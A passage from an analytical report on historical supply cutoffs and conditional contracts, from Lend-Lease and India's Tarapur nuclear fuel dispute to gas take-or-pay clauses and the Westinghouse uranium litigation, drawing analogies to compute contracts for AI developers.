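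The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit overturned the award. It treated Bennett's test of changed circumstances as a non-binding remark, and held that a termination is a breach only if the official acted in bad faith or abused his discretion. Because competition law now required fresh bids when a job changed greatly, the Corps had reasonable grounds to terminate even if its estimate was wrong. The court still gave cancelling "simply to acquire a better bargain from another source" as an example of bad faith. In a case described by Holland & Knight (2010), the contractor Sigal used this principle to win a claim after the government stopped it from doing extra work at the agreed unit price.

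Without that limit, a supplier would bear the loss when prices rose and lose the contract when they fell. But the supplier must prove why an official cancelled, and the same court acknowledged that contractors have rarely proved bad faith. The settlement paid on termination is a more dependable protection than the motive test. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government’s Convenience* describes this settlement as partly the price the government pays for its right to terminate.

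A developer with such a right could pause its work more cheaply than Anthropic can under its take-or-pay contracts. It would owe the supplier's costs and a profit on the service already delivered. But the saving might be modest, because a cloud company buys the chips and builds the data centre before the customer uses them, whereas a shell maker spends much of its money as it makes the shells. The saving would depend largely on how easily the supplier could rent the chips and data centre to someone else.

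### The conditions on Lend-Lease

Under Lend-Lease the American government was the supplier. The Act of 11 March 1941 allowed the President to sell, lend, lease or give war supplies to any country whose defence he considered vital to that of the United States. He also set the terms, and repayment could be any "direct or indirect benefit" he thought satisfactory. The programme provided about $50 billion of aid, including roughly $31 billion to the British Empire and $11 billion to the Soviet Union.

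The Act required every recipient to promise not to transfer the supplies to anyone else, or let anyone but its own officials and agents use them, without the President's consent. Britain accepted this in its master agreement of February 1942, and the Soviet Union did so in June. Both also agreed that, when the emergency ended, they would return any surviving equipment the President wanted back.

Another condition restricted British exports. American manufacturers complained that Britain might use free American steel to make goods for export and undercut them. In September 1941 the British government declared that it would not use Lend-Lease materials for exports, or export similar goods made from materials that were scarce in the United States. By 1944 Britain's exports had fallen to less than a third of their pre-war volume, mainly because its factories and workers had switched to war production.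 The condition made it harder for Britain to rebuild its export trade, which increased its need for further American aid.

The United States promised much less in return. Under the master agreements it would keep supplying whatever the President authorised, so he decided the quantity. Yearly protocols gave the Soviet Union somewhat firmer assurances by listing the goods it would receive, but they allowed cuts if shipping losses, production failures or other military needs made them necessary. In the terms used above, supply was revocable at discretion, with no notice period and no payment for stopping.

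### The halt in May 1945

In April 1945 Congress renewed the Lend-Lease Act but barred its use for post-war relief and reconstruction. Germany surrendered on 8 May. Three days later President Truman approved an order to cut shipments to the Soviet Union. The order exempted supplies for a Soviet campaign against Japan and parts for industrial plants that the United States had already begun to deliver.

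Officials applied the order more severely than most of the government had intended. On 12 May they stopped loading ships in port and told some already at sea to turn back. Other officials protested, and within about a day the ships resumed their voyages. Truman wrote in his memoirs that he had signed the order without reading it. A discretionary power can therefore lead to an abrupt stop that its holder did not really choose.

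The Americans had sound grounds for stopping, because Congress had authorised the programme for the war and the war in Europe was over. But on 27 May Stalin told Truman's envoy, Harry Hopkins, that the manner of the cut had been "unfortunate and even brutal", and that if the Americans had meant it as pressure, they had made a fundamental mistake. They had attached no demand to the cut, so he could not tell whether they were ending a programme on schedule or punishing him over some other dispute, such as the one about Poland's government.

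Stopping supplies would also have put little pressure on the Soviet Union. Soviet forces no longer needed American trucks and food to survive a German invasion, so their loss, L in the deterrence inequality, was much smaller than in 1942. The United States wanted Soviet help against Japan and kept sending supplies for that campaign. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan in August, as it had promised at Yalta in February.

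### August 1945 and the goods on the way

Britain had more to lose when Truman announced the end of Lend-Lease on 21 August, a week after Japan agreed to surrender. It had expected time to adjust, since it still depended on American food and could not yet export enough to pay for it. Prime Minister Clement Attlee told Parliament that the decision left the country in a very serious financial position. Shortly before the announcement, the economist John Maynard Keynes had warned ministers that Britain might face a "financial Dunkirk".

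Governments could still receive goods that were already on the way or that the United States had ordered for them, but they now had to pay. The United States offered them 30 years' credit at 2⅜ per cent interest. The offer let recipients finish what they had started and spared American factories some cancelled orders, but it turned free supplies into a debt when the recipients had little choice.

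Britain sent Keynes to Washington to ask for help, and in December 1945 the United States agreed to lend it $3.75 billion at 2 per cent, repayable in 50 annual instalments from 1951. Britain also agreed to pay $650 million, on the same terms, for goods on the way and the Lend-Lease property it kept, a small fraction of the value of what it had received. In exchange for the loan, the Americans required Britain, within a year of the loan taking effect, to let other countries convert the sterling they earned in current trade into dollars. Britain did so in July 1947 but lost dollars so quickly that it suspended convertibility about five weeks later. It finished repaying the loan in 2006.

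One can call this hold-up, since the United States obtained terms that would have been harder to get while it needed Britain's army. But the United States had never promised to pay for Britain's recovery, and its loan was cheaper than any Britain could have found elsewhere. Britain's mistake was to plan on supplies continuing for a while when the United States had no duty to continue them.

The Soviet Union signed its own credit agreement in October 1945 for goods still on order. The United States stopped deliveries at the end of 1946, before all the goods had shipped, and the two governments argued for decades about the wider Lend-Lease bill. In 1972 they settled on $722 million, and the Soviet Union expected trade benefits in return. It paid only a small part of the settlement after Congress attached conditions about emigration to those benefits.

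The duty to return equipment was also hard to enforce once the United States had no further shipments to withhold. It spent years asking for its ships. In 1949 it recovered 27 of the 28 frigates it had lent to the Soviet Navy, but many smaller vessels stayed in Soviet hands until the mid-1950s and others never came back.

### Two battleships for the Ottoman Empire

In the summer of 1914 two British companies were completing battleships for the Ottoman navy. Armstrong was building the *Sultan Osman* on the Tyne and Vickers the *Reşadiye* at Barrow. The Ottoman government had paid much of the price, partly with donations from the public, and about 500 of its sailors were waiting on the Tyne to take the *Sultan Osman* home.

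In early August, days before Britain entered the war, Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, had both ships seized. He wanted them for Britain's fleet and wanted to keep them out of an enemy's. The Ottomans had not breached their contracts, and the shipbuilders had not asked to be released. As with an export ban, the decision came from a government that was not a party to the sale. The shipbuilders could not have prevented the seizure, and suing them would not have brought the ships back.

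Britain offered to return the ships after the war or pay for them. Later in August it also offered £1,000 for each day it kept them, but only from the day the last German sailors left Ottoman territory. By then Germany had provided its own warships *Goeben* and *Breslau* as replacements. They had reached the Dardanelles on 10 August, and the Ottoman government announced that it had bought them. Their German crews stayed aboard. At the end of October these ships led an attack on Russian ports in the Black Sea, and within days the Ottoman Empire was at war with Russia, Britain and France.

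Britain never paid for the battleships it took, and Turkey gave up its claim to the money in the 1923 Lausanne peace treaty.

The seizure angered the Ottoman public and made the German ships more welcome, but it does not fully explain why the empire entered the war. Ottoman leaders had proposed an alliance to Germany in July and signed it secretly on 2 August, the day before Britain formally told them it was taking the ships.

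### Who could stop, and at what price

| | American war contracts | Lend-Lease | Ottoman battleships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped supply | The buyer | The supplying government | The government of the suppliers' country |
| Ground | The goods were no longer needed | The war that justified the aid had ended | Britain needed the ships for its own defence |
| Right to stop | In the contract, a statute or regulations | In the President's discretion over what to supply | The state's power over ships in its own ports |
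| Compensation | Costs, and profit on work done | None, but credit for goods on the way | Offered on conditions, never paid |
| What the other side did next | Settled its claims and returned to civilian work | Britain took a loan with conditions; the Soviet Union protested but fought Japan | Accepted two German ships and entered the war on Germany's side |

The munitions makers probably had the least secure orders of the three, since the government was almost certain to cancel many of them when peace came. They invested anyway because they knew how much they would be paid if their orders were cancelled. The Ottoman contracts looked much firmer but gave the buyer far less protection. A company that rents chips in a foreign country has a similar problem, because its contract with the data centre's owner doesn't bind that country's government. The company could ask the government for a separate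 promise, or keep some of its capacity elsewhere.

The reason for stopping also affected how the other side responded. A munitions maker could see that the war was over and had little cause to take the cancellation as an insult. Stalin could see it too, but the sudden recall of ships at sea made him suspect another motive. If a compute supplier enforced a safety condition by cutting a customer off without naming the breach, the customer could likewise mistake the cutoff for a commercial manoeuvre, and it would not know what to change to get its supply back.

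## American nuclear fuel for India's Tarapur reactors

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply a nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, with all the enriched uranium it needed for 30 years. In return, India restricted its use of the fuel and accepted inspections. The promise was much firmer than the one behind Lend-Lease, which Britain lost in 1945 because the United States had never said how long supplies would continue. Of the older cases, Tarapur is the closest to a long-term compute contract with conditions on use. The agreement broke down about halfway through its term, even though American officials accepted that India had kept its promises about Tarapur.

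### What each side promised in 1963

Under the agreement, published in the United Nations' *Recueil des Traités* (1964), the American Atomic Energy Commission would sell India all the enriched uranium that Tarapur's two reactors required, and India would run them only on that fuel and on material produced from it. The agreement capped the total at 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. The yearly shipments India requested in the late 1970s each contained about 487 kilograms, so the cap allowed almost 30 of them.

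India owned the fuel but guaranteed that it would not use it for atomic weapons, weapons research or "any other military purpose". It also needed American consent to pass the fuel to another country. Reprocessing was a particular worry because it extracts plutonium from used fuel, and plutonium can be used in bombs as well as reactors. India could reprocess the fuel in its own facilities only if both governments determined that inspections would still be effective.

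India could not build up a large reserve either, so it remained dependent on the next delivery. It could hold only enough uranium to load both reactors fully, plus whatever the two governments thought necessary for continuous operation.

The United States could suspend or end the agreement, and demand its fuel back, if India broke the inspection rules or its guarantees and did not fix the breach within a reasonable time. This is ordinary termination for cause with a cure period. Either government could also leave the agreement if the two failed to agree on terms for international inspection, but it had to give the other enough notice to adjust. No clause let the United States stop deliveries over India's conduct at other sites. The article on equipment made exports subject to American laws and licence requirements, while the article on fuel had no such wording but left delivery terms to a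 separate contract.

### How inspectors checked the fuel

Nuclear inspections, known as safeguards, consist mainly of bookkeeping backed by visits. India had to report monthly on the nuclear material that Tarapur received, produced, used and shipped out, and to report any loss as soon as it was discovered. American officials could visit the station and take their own measurements, and could enter other Indian plants while those plants held material from Tarapur. Under a three-way agreement signed in January 1971, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took on the inspections.

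An inspector takes the previous stock, adds arrivals, subtracts removals and compares the result with what is there. If a store held 300 fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods), received 60 and sent away 50, the inspector should find 310. An unbroken seal indicates that nobody has opened a container since the last visit, and cameras can record movements around a storage pool between visits.

Inspectors can easily count the fuel assemblies while they are intact, because they are large objects with serial numbers. Once a reprocessing plant has dissolved them, inspectors must measure plutonium in liquids and powders, which is harder. If a plant processed 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, a measurement error of 1 per cent could hide 10 kilograms, more than the 8 kilograms the IAEA assumes is enough for a bomb.

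These checks covered only Tarapur's material. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The reactor, which international inspectors did not monitor, also contained American heavy water that India had promised to use only for peaceful purposes. Tarapur's accounts could therefore have been accurate on the day of the test. An auditor in a rented data centre would have the same problem, because a customer could follow every rule there and train a dangerous model somewhere else.

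India called its nuclear test peaceful, but in 1970 the United States had told it not to use American materials in any nuclear explosive. Indian officials also claimed that all the material was Indian, and the State Department initially backed that claim. Sarkar (2019) writes in *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”* that by the summer of 1976 the Ford administration could no longer deny that India might have used American material. The promise about heavy water was clear enough, but without inspections the United States took two years to concede even that possibility.

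### A new condition on an old contract

The United States kept supplying Tarapur after India's 1974 nuclear test, but that year it obtained a further promise from India to use the fuel only for the power station, which ruled out even a "peaceful" explosion. It also created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2009).

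Congress then changed the terms with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978. To receive American nuclear exports, countries outside the recognised nuclear powers now had to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear facilities. For India, this included facilities it had built on its own. India said it would accept only if every other country did the same, including those with nuclear weapons.

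The Act allowed up to two years for negotiation. After that, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, could not approve fuel for a country that had refused full inspection. But the President could overrule the Commission if withholding the fuel would seriously harm efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons or would endanger American security. Congress then had 60 days of continuous session to block the shipment by a vote of both houses.

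The Commission had already passed one application to Carter in April 1978 without approving it, and he authorised the export three days later in *Executive Order 12055* (Carter, 1978). In March 1979 the Commission approved another shipment itself, over the objections of two commissioners. The third decision, in 1980, was the first in which the requirement for full inspection mattered directly.

| Decision | Uranium | Commission | President | Congress |
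|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1978 | About 7.6 tonnes | Did not approve | Authorised it | House refused to block it, 227–181; no Senate vote |
| March 1979 | 16.8 tonnes | Approved | Not needed | Not needed |
| May and June 1980 | 39.7 tonnes, in two shipments | Did not approve, 4–0 | Authorised it | House voted to block it, 298–97; Senate refused, 48–46 |

### The dispute over a deadline

*The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), the record of two days of U.S. Senate hearings that June, contains both sides' legal arguments. The new condition applied to any application filed after 10 September 1979, and to any earlier application whose first export "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980. India's agent had filed both applications before September, but the government had not decided on them by March.

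The trigger included a date, but the State Department and the Commission's lawyers still disagreed about whether it had occurred. The State Department argued that "would occur" referred to the date the applicant had reasonably planned. Both shipments had been due before March 1980, and the American government had caused the delay. The Commission's lawyers replied that Congress had wanted a firm cutoff. They pointed to a 1975 application to send uranium to South Africa, which was still pending. On the State Department's reading, that application would be exempt from the condition however long officials took to decide.

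The Commission sided with its lawyers on 16 May. It also doubted that India's existing promises would last, because India regarded them as binding only while American fuel kept coming. John Ahearne, the chairman, had supported the 1979 shipment partly because Prime Minister Morarji Desai had turned away from nuclear explosions. By 1980 Indira Gandhi was back in office and would not rule out more "peaceful" experiments.

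The two sides also disagreed about how urgently India needed the fuel. The Commission's staff estimated that existing supplies could keep the reactors running until about the end of 1982. The State Department said India had almost no fresh fuel left for the plant that turned uranium into fuel assemblies. Both could be right, since that plant needs uranium long before the reactors do. Ahearne told the hearings that the first shipment would have to go by air in August 1980 to keep the plant supplied, but the second could wait until about September 1981.

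The possibility of a cutoff had probably reduced India's electricity output before any cutoff happened. To save fuel, India replaced an average of 56 assemblies at each refuelling in 1977 and 1978, instead of the optimal 85. The State Department put the resulting power at about 70 per cent of the design level and attributed the shortfall mainly to uncertainty over American supplies. The Commission's staff added that India had also been short of space for used fuel.

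### Used fuel as a hostage

By 1980 the United States had sent more than 200 tonnes of uranium, and the used fuel at Tarapur contained over 1,000 kilograms of plutonium. India held that if deliveries stopped, it would be free to reprocess this fuel as it wished. Henry Rowen, a professor at Stanford University, told the U.S. Senate that the plutonium was "a kind of hostage" and that India's position amounted to blackmail.

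India and the United States disagreed over whether India's duties depended on continued supply. India treated its duties as given in exchange for fuel, so the United States could not hold India to them if it stopped delivering. The United States answered that the guarantees covered fuel already delivered, whatever happened to later shipments. The agreement does not directly settle this. Its guarantee against military use applies to any material transferred under the agreement and does not mention continued deliveries.

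Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought that fear of India's reaction would lead the United States to keep shipping fuel until the agreement ended in 1993. Each delivery would add to the plutonium in India and leave less fuel for the United States to withhold. He said that if Americans were "now worried about 100 bombs' worth of plutonium", they would later worry twice as much about 200. Deliveries of chips to G42 similarly weaken the American government's threat to withhold more.

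Rowen proposed making further supply conditional on India returning the used fuel. In exchange, the United States could cancel part of India's debt for the station, since India had repaid only $11 million of a $72 million American loan at 0.75 per cent interest. Returning the fuel would have stopped India from using it as leverage, but the 1963 agreement gave the United States no general right to take it back. India would have had to agree, and the United States would have needed somewhere to store the fuel.

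In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) authorised the export of 39,718 kilograms of new fuel on 19 June. He argued that a refusal would let India claim that the United States had broken the agreement and that India was free to reprocess the old fuel. He also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, a reason unrelated to whether India had met the condition.

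The House of Representatives voted 298–97 on 18 September to block the export, according to *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India* by LCV, a campaign group that supported the motion. Six days later, the Senate voted 48–46 against blocking it. Both houses had to agree to block the export, so Carter's order stood.

### Whether the cutoff changed India's conduct

The fuel Carter authorised was the last the United States approved under the 1963 agreement. In July 1982 Gandhi and President Reagan agreed that France would take over as supplier. Their governments amended the agreement on 30 November through an exchange of notes listed in the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States of America* and India. India got fuel without opening its other facilities to inspection, inspections continued at Tarapur, and the United States avoided making another exception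 to its own law.

France supplied the station until the agreement expired in 1993. By then the Nuclear Suppliers Group had adopted a rule much like the American one, and France applied it. India then bought fuel from China in 1995 and from Russia in 2001. Each replacement supplier reduced the buyer's loss from a cutoff, which is L in the deterrence inequality.

India never accepted the American demand for inspection of all its facilities, and it tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. These were its first tests in 24 years, but Desai's opposition to nuclear explosions explains part of that gap, and the American threat did not stop Gandhi from keeping the option open. Sarkar concludes that Carter's diplomacy with Desai in 1978 also achieved little of substance.

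Concessions had not produced progress either. Senator Abraham Ribicoff told the U.S. Senate hearings that the United States had made two large ones, by not protesting about the heavy water and by continuing shipments in 1979. India wanted to keep the ability to make nuclear weapons, and gaining or losing fuel for one power station probably mattered too little to change that.

The cutoff taught India to distrust the United States. Decades later, Chellaney (2010), in *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*, still complained that it had left Tarapur "high and dry", although he dates the American action to the mid-1970s, when shipments were continuing. The effect on other buyers is less clear. Rowen said that Japanese and European officials worried about American reliability but saw their own position as different from India's. Some had told him that continued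 shipments to India made American policy look unserious.

A wider embargo eventually had more influence. After 1992 most exporters would not sell to India, and by 2008 it was so short of uranium that many of its reactors were running at about half capacity. To regain access to the world market, India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, but it kept the other eight and its weapons programme exempt. It made this concession when many suppliers were refusing to sell and offered to resume, whereas the United States alone had offered only to continue supplying one station.

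### The fuel still at Tarapur

The French arrangement and the end of the agreement left unsettled who controls the old American fuel. India has long claimed the right to reprocess it, while the United States insisted that both governments had to agree first. Rowen had warned that the United States would have no rights over the fuel after 1993. The 30-year agreement has no clause keeping its restrictions in force after it expires, but its guarantee against military use has no end date.

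India did not carry out the threat that had worried Carter. In 1994 it made a new agreement with the IAEA that kept Tarapur under inspection, although the American agreement had expired. It had a practical reason, since the station still needed imported fuel and a seller was likely to demand inspections. It also appears to have left the American fuel in storage.

In 2010 the two countries agreed on procedures for reprocessing American-supplied fuel under a newer treaty. According to Chellaney, the United States can still suspend its consent, for instance on national security grounds. A buyer that builds an expensive reprocessing plant in reliance on that consent therefore takes the same kind of risk India took at Tarapur.

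### The fuel assurances of 2008

India wanted protection against another cutoff before it accepted more inspections. The new nuclear trade treaty came into force on 6 December 2008, according to the U.S. and Indian governments' *Arrangements and Procedures*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* says that Congress had prepared for it in 2006 with a law that let the President waive several requirements of the Atomic Energy Act.

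Under the treaty, the United States would help India seek a supply agreement with the IAEA and support an Indian fuel reserve to cover disruptions over the lifetime of its reactors. If supply still failed, the two governments would call together friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore it. India also noted that it might take undefined "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running.

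The reserve reversed the 1963 rule that had kept India's stocks small. A buyer with five years of fuel has five years to find another seller, so a threat to stop deliveries is much weaker. Congress saw this problem and urged in its 2006 law that any reserve match reasonable operating needs.

The assurances were also weaker than they sounded. President Bush told Congress that they were political commitments, which the treaty did not make legally binding. His officials explained that they covered disruptions that were not India's fault, such as a trade war, and would not protect India if it tested another weapon. Chellaney points out that the United States kept its legal right to end cooperation and gave only political assurances that it would reserve this right for extraordinary circumstances. India had received a more binding promise in 1963, but a later law overrode it. Being able to buy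 from several countries probably protected India better than a stronger promise from one of them would have.

### The IAEA's fuel bank

In December 2010, the IAEA approved a different remedy, a bank of enriched uranium that no single supplier controls. The bank opened in October 2019 at a metallurgical plant in Kazakhstan and can hold 90 tonnes, roughly enough to run one large reactor for three years. At the rate India requested in the late 1970s, 90 tonnes would have supplied Tarapur for more than four years. Governments and a private charity, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gave about $150 million to set up and run the bank.

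A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It must have accepted inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, and the IAEA must have found no diversion of the country's declared material. The agency's board must not be considering a dispute about the country's compliance. The agency's director general decides whether a country qualifies. The buyer pays the market price in advance, and the agency uses the money to refill the stock.

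India would have failed the inspection test in 1980 and would fail it now. The bank protects a country that has met the suppliers' main condition from a cutoff over something else, such as a trade dispute, but it does not help a country escape that condition. It therefore weakens hold-up threats without weakening the enforcement of inspections, provided that the director general stays independent of the suppliers.

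No country is known to have used the bank. This may be because the ordinary market has worked well or because the bank has discouraged suppliers from making threats. A similar reserve for compute would be harder to maintain because enriched uranium can be stored in steel cylinders for decades, whereas AI chips lose much of their value within a few years even if unused.

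## Long-term coal, gas and uranium contracts

Tarapur lost its American fuel because Congress changed the law, but American energy companies in the 1970s and 1980s tried to escape binding contracts because market prices had moved far from the contract prices. Their industries also provide some of the best evidence on why companies sign long-term contracts, because economists could compare many contracts for similar goods.

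### Why coal buyers signed long contracts

Joskow (1987), in *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments*, studied 277 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities. He compared the contract lengths agreed at signing with three signs of relationship-specific investment. The first was whether the power station was built beside the mine, because then neither has a convenient alternative to the other. The second was the coal's region, because western coal varies more between mines than Appalachian coal, and a boiler designed for one type may burn another badly. The third was the yearly quantity, because a mine that loses a very large buyer may struggle to sell that much coal elsewhere. He found strong support for the view that companies commit for longer when such investments matter more, as the theory of hold-up predicts.

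Kerkvliet and Shogren (2001), in *The Determinants of Coal Contract Duration for the Powder River Basin*, examined 89 contracts signed between 1972 and 1984 for coal from one area of Wyoming. Contracts were longer when the mine had invested more in its reserves and the utility had built generating units for that particular coal. Companies that had dealt with each other before signed shorter contracts, perhaps because they trusted each other.

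These comparisons cannot prove that the investments caused the long contracts, because the contracts may have caused the investments. A utility that has decided to buy from one mine for 30 years has a good reason to build its power station there. Kacker (2016), in *Regulation and Contract Design*, addressed this problem by studying a change that the companies did not choose. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 altered how utilities bought coal, but affected some utilities more than others. Kacker compared how the two groups' contracts changed, and found wide support for the theory's prediction about how contracts change when investments become less specific. The method assumes that the two groups' contracts would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

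Contracts also became shorter as spot markets, which sell coal for prompt delivery, gave mines and power stations more alternatives. If compute follows the same pattern, a developer will want its longest contracts for data centres built to its own design and accept shorter ones for standard chips that many suppliers rent out.

The terms of a long contract can change before it ends. Over two decades, American utilities paid roughly 7 to 20 per cent less for coal under fixed-price contracts than under other contracts. But the parties were more likely to renegotiate fixed prices than prices that rose automatically with costs.

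### How take-or-pay works

Gas contracts usually set a minimum payment too. Pipeline companies at that time bought gas from producers and resold it, mostly to local distributors. Suppose a pipeline company agrees to buy 100 units a year at $3 each and must pay for at least 80. If it takes only 50, it pays $150 for those and another $90 for the shortfall of 30.

Many contracts let the buyer collect the prepaid gas later, as "make-up" gas, but typically only for a few years and only after it had taken the current year's minimum. The table shows the pipeline's case over three years at an unchanged price.

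| Year | Units taken | Payment | Prepaid units still to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $240 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | $240 | 40 |
| 3 | 100 | $240 | 20 |

In the third year the pipeline pays for 80 units and collects another 20 it has already paid for. Over the three years it pays $720 for 220 units, or about $3.27 each. If its right to make-up gas then expires, it loses the last 20 units, which cost it $60. The right is worth little to a buyer whose sales stay low, because that buyer never takes more than the yearly minimum. Anthropic would find it even harder to make up a shortfall under the minimum payments it owes cloud companies, because an idle hour on a chip can't be sold the next year the way gas left underground can.

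### Choosing the minimum

Masten and Crocker (1985), in *Efficient adaptation in long-term contracts*, treat the minimum as a way to make the buyer consider the producer's loss when the buyer refuses gas. If the producer could sell a refused unit later for the equivalent of $2 today, the pipeline should take the unit only if it values it at $2 or more. At a contract price of $3, a $1 charge for refusing has this effect. A pipeline that values the gas at $1.80 refuses it, because taking it would lose $1.20 and refusing loses $1. A pipeline that values the gas at $2.20 takes it, because taking it loses only 80 cents.

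The best charge, as a share of the price, is therefore

t = (P − A) / P,

where P is the contract price and A is what the gas is worth to the producer if this buyer refuses it. Here t is one third. A pipeline deciding whether to take all of its gas or none would face that charge if the contract set the minimum at a third of the full quantity.

An 80 per cent minimum would raise the cost of refusing gas to $2.40 a unit, so the pipeline would take any unit worth more than 60 cents to it. If it took a unit worth $1 that the producer could have sold later for $2, the two companies together would lose $1. A pipeline with several suppliers would also tend to cut purchases first under the contracts with the lowest minimums, even if that gas was the cheapest.

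The formula implies a lower minimum where the producer can easily sell to someone else. Research on American gas fields found that minimums were lower where more pipelines competed to buy. As with coal, the comparison does not establish the cause, because a field with only one pipeline may also be remote or expensive to drill.

Masten and Crocker argue that federal price ceilings pushed take-or-pay minimums too high. A pipeline competing for scarce gas could not legally offer more than the ceiling price, so it offered to bear more of the risk. *The Take-or-Pay Wars* describes how pipelines outbid one another with stronger take-or-pay clauses, until no producer would sign without one. Crocker and Masten (1988), in *Mitigating Contractual Hazards*, found that these distorted terms made it more expensive to be bound by a long contract, which led to shorter contracts. However, Hubbard and Weiner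 (1986), in *Regulation and Long-Term Contracting in US Natural Gas Markets*, modelled a single buyer and seller and concluded that take-or-pay was likely in any uncertain market, with or without regulation.

### Gas that the pipelines could not sell

*Gas Inventory Charges* (1990) explains that until the early 1980s, interstate pipelines took practically all the gas they had contracted to buy, so the minimums cost them almost nothing. Then demand and energy prices fell, while the prices in many contracts stayed fixed or kept rising. The pipelines owed producers for gas that they could not resell at the contract price.

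By the end of 1985, pipelines had paid $3.5 billion in settlements but still faced an estimated $6.5 billion in take-or-pay claims, including $1.4 billion in litigation or court-ordered arbitration. Analysts expected another $7.2 billion to build up in 1986. A trade journal forecast in 1987 that the liabilities would reach $11.7 billion by the end of that year. These figures are what pipelines would have owed if producers had enforced every clause, but many renegotiated or waived their claims. A producer that insisted on full payment would have faced years in court and might have bankrupted its main customer.

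The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) worsened the pipelines' position in 1985 with Order 436, which encouraged them to carry gas that customers had bought directly from producers. Those customers no longer needed the pipelines' own expensive gas. *Take-or-pay provisions in natural gas contracts* reports that FERC assumed market pressure would lead producers and pipelines to renegotiate. But an appeals court vacated the order in 1987, partly because FERC had not dealt with the take-or-pay debts. FERC readopted the rules on an interim basis that August as Order 500, according to its Order No. 636.

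Under Order 500, a producer that wanted a pipeline to carry its gas to another customer had to credit that gas against the pipeline's debt to it. The order also let a pipeline pass on part of the cost of settling these debts if it absorbed at least a quarter. For instance, a pipeline that paid $100 million to settle and absorbed $30 million could recover $30 million through fixed charges and the remaining $40 million through a surcharge on the gas it carried.

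FERC let pipelines divide the fixed charges among their customers according to how much each had cut its purchases in earlier years. The Justice Department (1989) explained in a brief that an appeals court had found this unlawful under the filed rate doctrine, which prevents a regulated company from later charging more for past sales than its published rates allowed. The doctrine also makes sense in terms of incentives, since a distributor that bought less gas in 1984 because it was expensive could not change that decision when the bill arrived years later.

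OGJ's *Settlements Reduce Take or Pay Exposure* reports that unresolved claims against pipelines fell from $2.7 billion at the end of March 1989 to a lower total by the end of September, although 14 pipelines had incurred new ones in between. The figures come from a survey by the pipelines' trade association, which covered companies responsible for 91 per cent of American deliveries. The association complained that the crediting scheme had so far achieved little. It also thought FERC could have resolved between $900 million and $2.3 billion of the claims by using its Natural Gas Act powers, which FERC had declined to do.

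Some pipelines could not pass the cost on. Customers of Columbia Gas Transmission claimed that it had bought gas imprudently and overcharged them. Judge Harry Edwards, writing for the D.C. Circuit, describes a 1985 settlement in which Columbia gave up its right to recover certain costs from its customers in exchange for release from much of this potential liability. Columbia filed for bankruptcy in 1991, which allowed it to reject contracts for overpriced gas. The gas producers were left with claims for damages against a company that could not pay all its debts on time.

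### Westinghouse and the price of uranium

Westinghouse, a manufacturer of nuclear reactors, had promised to sell uranium for too little, whereas the buyers in the gas disputes had promised to pay too much. It did so to win reactor orders from electric utilities that were unsure about nuclear power. Florida Power & Light, for example, insisted on buying reactors and fuel as a package. In the resulting contract, Westinghouse agreed to supply the uranium for the first ten years of operation at a fixed price (Russell 1987, *Florida Power & Light Company v. Westinghouse Electric Corporation*).

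Westinghouse eventually owed its customers about 80 million pounds of uranium oxide. At first it covered these promises by buying uranium under fixed-price contracts, but it stopped in 1972, according to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 9*. It was now betting that the price would not rise. It had agreed to sell to the utilities at $6 to $8 a pound, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Energy report* (1975), and the market price had been in that range for over a decade. By September 1975 it was $26, and it later passed $40.

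On 8 September 1975, Westinghouse wrote to its customers that it would not deliver all the uranium it had promised. Published counts of the utilities affected range from 15 to 27. A year earlier, Westinghouse had assured one of them, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, that the first fuel for two of its plants would arrive. TVA sued in October, saying that Westinghouse had enough uranium to meet its obligations through 1978 but was offering only 18 per cent of what TVA was due.

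By December, Westinghouse faced 13 federal lawsuits, each in a different district, according to the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *In re Westinghouse Electric Corp. Uranium Contracts Litigation* (1975). The panel sent them all to Judge Robert Merhige in Virginia. The utilities wanted either the uranium at the contract price or $2 billion in damages, about eight times Westinghouse's 1978 profit. Westinghouse was short roughly 60 million pounds, and multiplying that by $33 per pound, the difference between a contract price of $7 and a market price of $40, gives about the same sum.

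### Commercial impracticability

Westinghouse argued that the rise in price had made delivery commercially impracticable, and blamed the rise on the Arab oil embargo of 1973 and the policies of uranium-producing countries. The Uniform Commercial Code excuses a seller if an event makes performance impracticable and both parties had assumed, when they signed, that it would not happen. The classic successful claim is that of a farmer whose whole crop fails.

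Merhige (1981), in *Florida Power & Light Co. v. Westinghouse Elec. Corp.*, set out the test for impracticability most fully, in a related dispute over who had to remove used fuel from the utility's reactors. He asked whether performance had become impracticable, whether the cause was unforeseen, whether its absence was a basic assumption of the contract, and whether either party had accepted the risk. Higher costs alone are rarely enough, because a fixed price is meant to make the seller bear them. Merhige also judged the loss against the whole deal, including the sale of the reactors, so Westinghouse could not rely on the loss from one term alone.

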